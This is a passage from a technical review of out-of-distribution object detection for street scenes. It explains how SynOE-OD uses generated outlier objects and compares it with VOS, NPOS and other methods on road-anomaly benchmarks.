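An object detector may fail to draw any box around an unfamiliar object. VOS can't correct this, because it only scores boxes that the detector has already drawn. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* introduces SynOE-OD, which trains the detector to draw boxes around unfamiliar objects and give them an extra class:

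1. ChatGPT lists 90 things that would be unusual on a street, such as animals and household items.
2. Stable Diffusion paints one of them over a known object or onto an empty stretch of road.
3. Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for objects by name, checks the result and tightens the box around the new object. If it finds nothing, the box is dropped. If Stable Diffusion has painted another car in place of a car, the original picture returns.
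4. The detector trains on the edited scenes, with one extra class for all the painted objects.

The check in step 3 addresses the same problem that arises when a GAN copies its training data. Stable Diffusion had replaced 1,307 cars with other cars, and restoring the originals raised the detector's average precision on cars from 51.0% to 54.7%. The final training set had 10,702 street scenes with 82,197 known objects and 15,604 painted ones.

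The table shows how many real unfamiliar objects each detector found, followed by its average precision, which also penalizes false alarms and requires accurate boxes. For the detector trained without outliers, any box around an unfamiliar object counts as a success, whatever its label.

| Test set | No outliers | VOS | SynOE-OD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle, 557 objects | 142, 11.3% | 16, 1.4% | 474, 47.6% |
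| RoadAnomaly, 731 objects | 445, 2.4% | 291, 2.2% | 419, 25.2% |
| LostAndFound, 1,928 objects | 553, 5.4% | 334, 2.1% | 1,245, 29.8% |

Here VOS found fewer objects than a detector trained without outliers. SynOE-OD worked best on isolated obstacles seen from a vehicle, which resemble its training scenes. RoadAnomaly consists of web photographs, some with dense groups such as a flock of sheep, whereas each training scene had at most three painted objects. False alarms were still common. On LostAndFound, the detector drew 2,565 wrong boxes, about two for every correct one.

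In a separate benchmark, the best versions of SynOE-OD reached an average precision of 57.6% on RoadObstacle, 29.4% on RoadAnomaly and 39.2% on Fishyscapes. The strongest earlier method, which searches for objects by name and doesn't train on outliers, scored 48.5%, 22.7% and 22.7%. Accuracy on known objects fell by at most about two points.

Twenty of the 90 listed objects also occur in the test sets, so the detector might have succeeded because it had trained on them. The researchers retrained it without those 20 and, for comparison, without 20 others that don't occur in the tests. With the standard detector, precision on RoadObstacle fell from 48.7% to 47.2% without the overlapping objects and to 48.3% without the others. On LostAndFound it fell from 32.0% to 30.5% and 31.5% respectively. Most of the improvement therefore carries over to kinds of object that weren't in the training data.

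Other diffusion methods differ mainly in which part of the system learns from the outliers. BOOD (2025) moves a familiar image's features across the classifier's decision boundary and generates a training image from them. SyncOOD (2024) also paints objects into scenes, but trains a separate classifier on boxes the detector already draws. Dream-Box (2025) trains the part of the detector that proposes boxes and leaves the part that names objects unchanged. The paper argues that an extra class for outliers might not generalise, but the results of SynOE-OD suggest that it can in street scenes.

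### Where outside data enters

VOS and GCOS generate their outliers only from the features of familiar images, so their generators meet the strictest version of the "no outlier set" condition. NPOS does too, but the CLIP network in its main experiment had already been trained on a huge variety of objects. Even without further training, CLIP had an FPR95 of 24.7% on the same outliers, much better than the 41.9% of the retrained softmax classifier. The 36.1% that NPOS achieved with a ResNet-50 is a fairer measure of NPOS without CLIP's earlier training.

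For its main road tests, NFlowJS trains the flow on street scenes that the pixel classifier also uses. Its settings are less independent of real outliers. The detector divides the logits by a temperature of 2 before scoring, the value that worked best on validation images with real unfamiliar objects. Without the division, FPR95 on the large objects was 40.0% instead of 19.8%.

SynOE-OD needs no collection of real outliers, but it depends heavily on outside knowledge. Stable Diffusion can generate a penguin only because it was trained on pictures of penguins. ChatGPT supplies the list of objects, and Grounding DINO can check the results because it was trained on large labelled collections. The method is close to Outlier Exposure with generated images instead of collected ones. The detectors were also pretrained on other photographs before training on street scenes, but this can't explain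 the gain, because the detector trained without outliers had the same pretraining. No experiment replaces Stable Diffusion with a generator trained only on street scenes, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement depends on web images.

Borrowing this knowledge may be acceptable for a carmaker, but it is less useful where general image collections don't resemble the task. Grcić's group tested this on aerial photographs of Brasília, with boats and harbours as the unfamiliar objects. Training with objects cut from ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes, gave an average precision of 38.4%. Patches from a flow trained only on the familiar parts of the aerial photographs gave 44.1%. Patches from a GAN gave 31.7%, less than the 35.1% from maximum softmax without training on any outliers.
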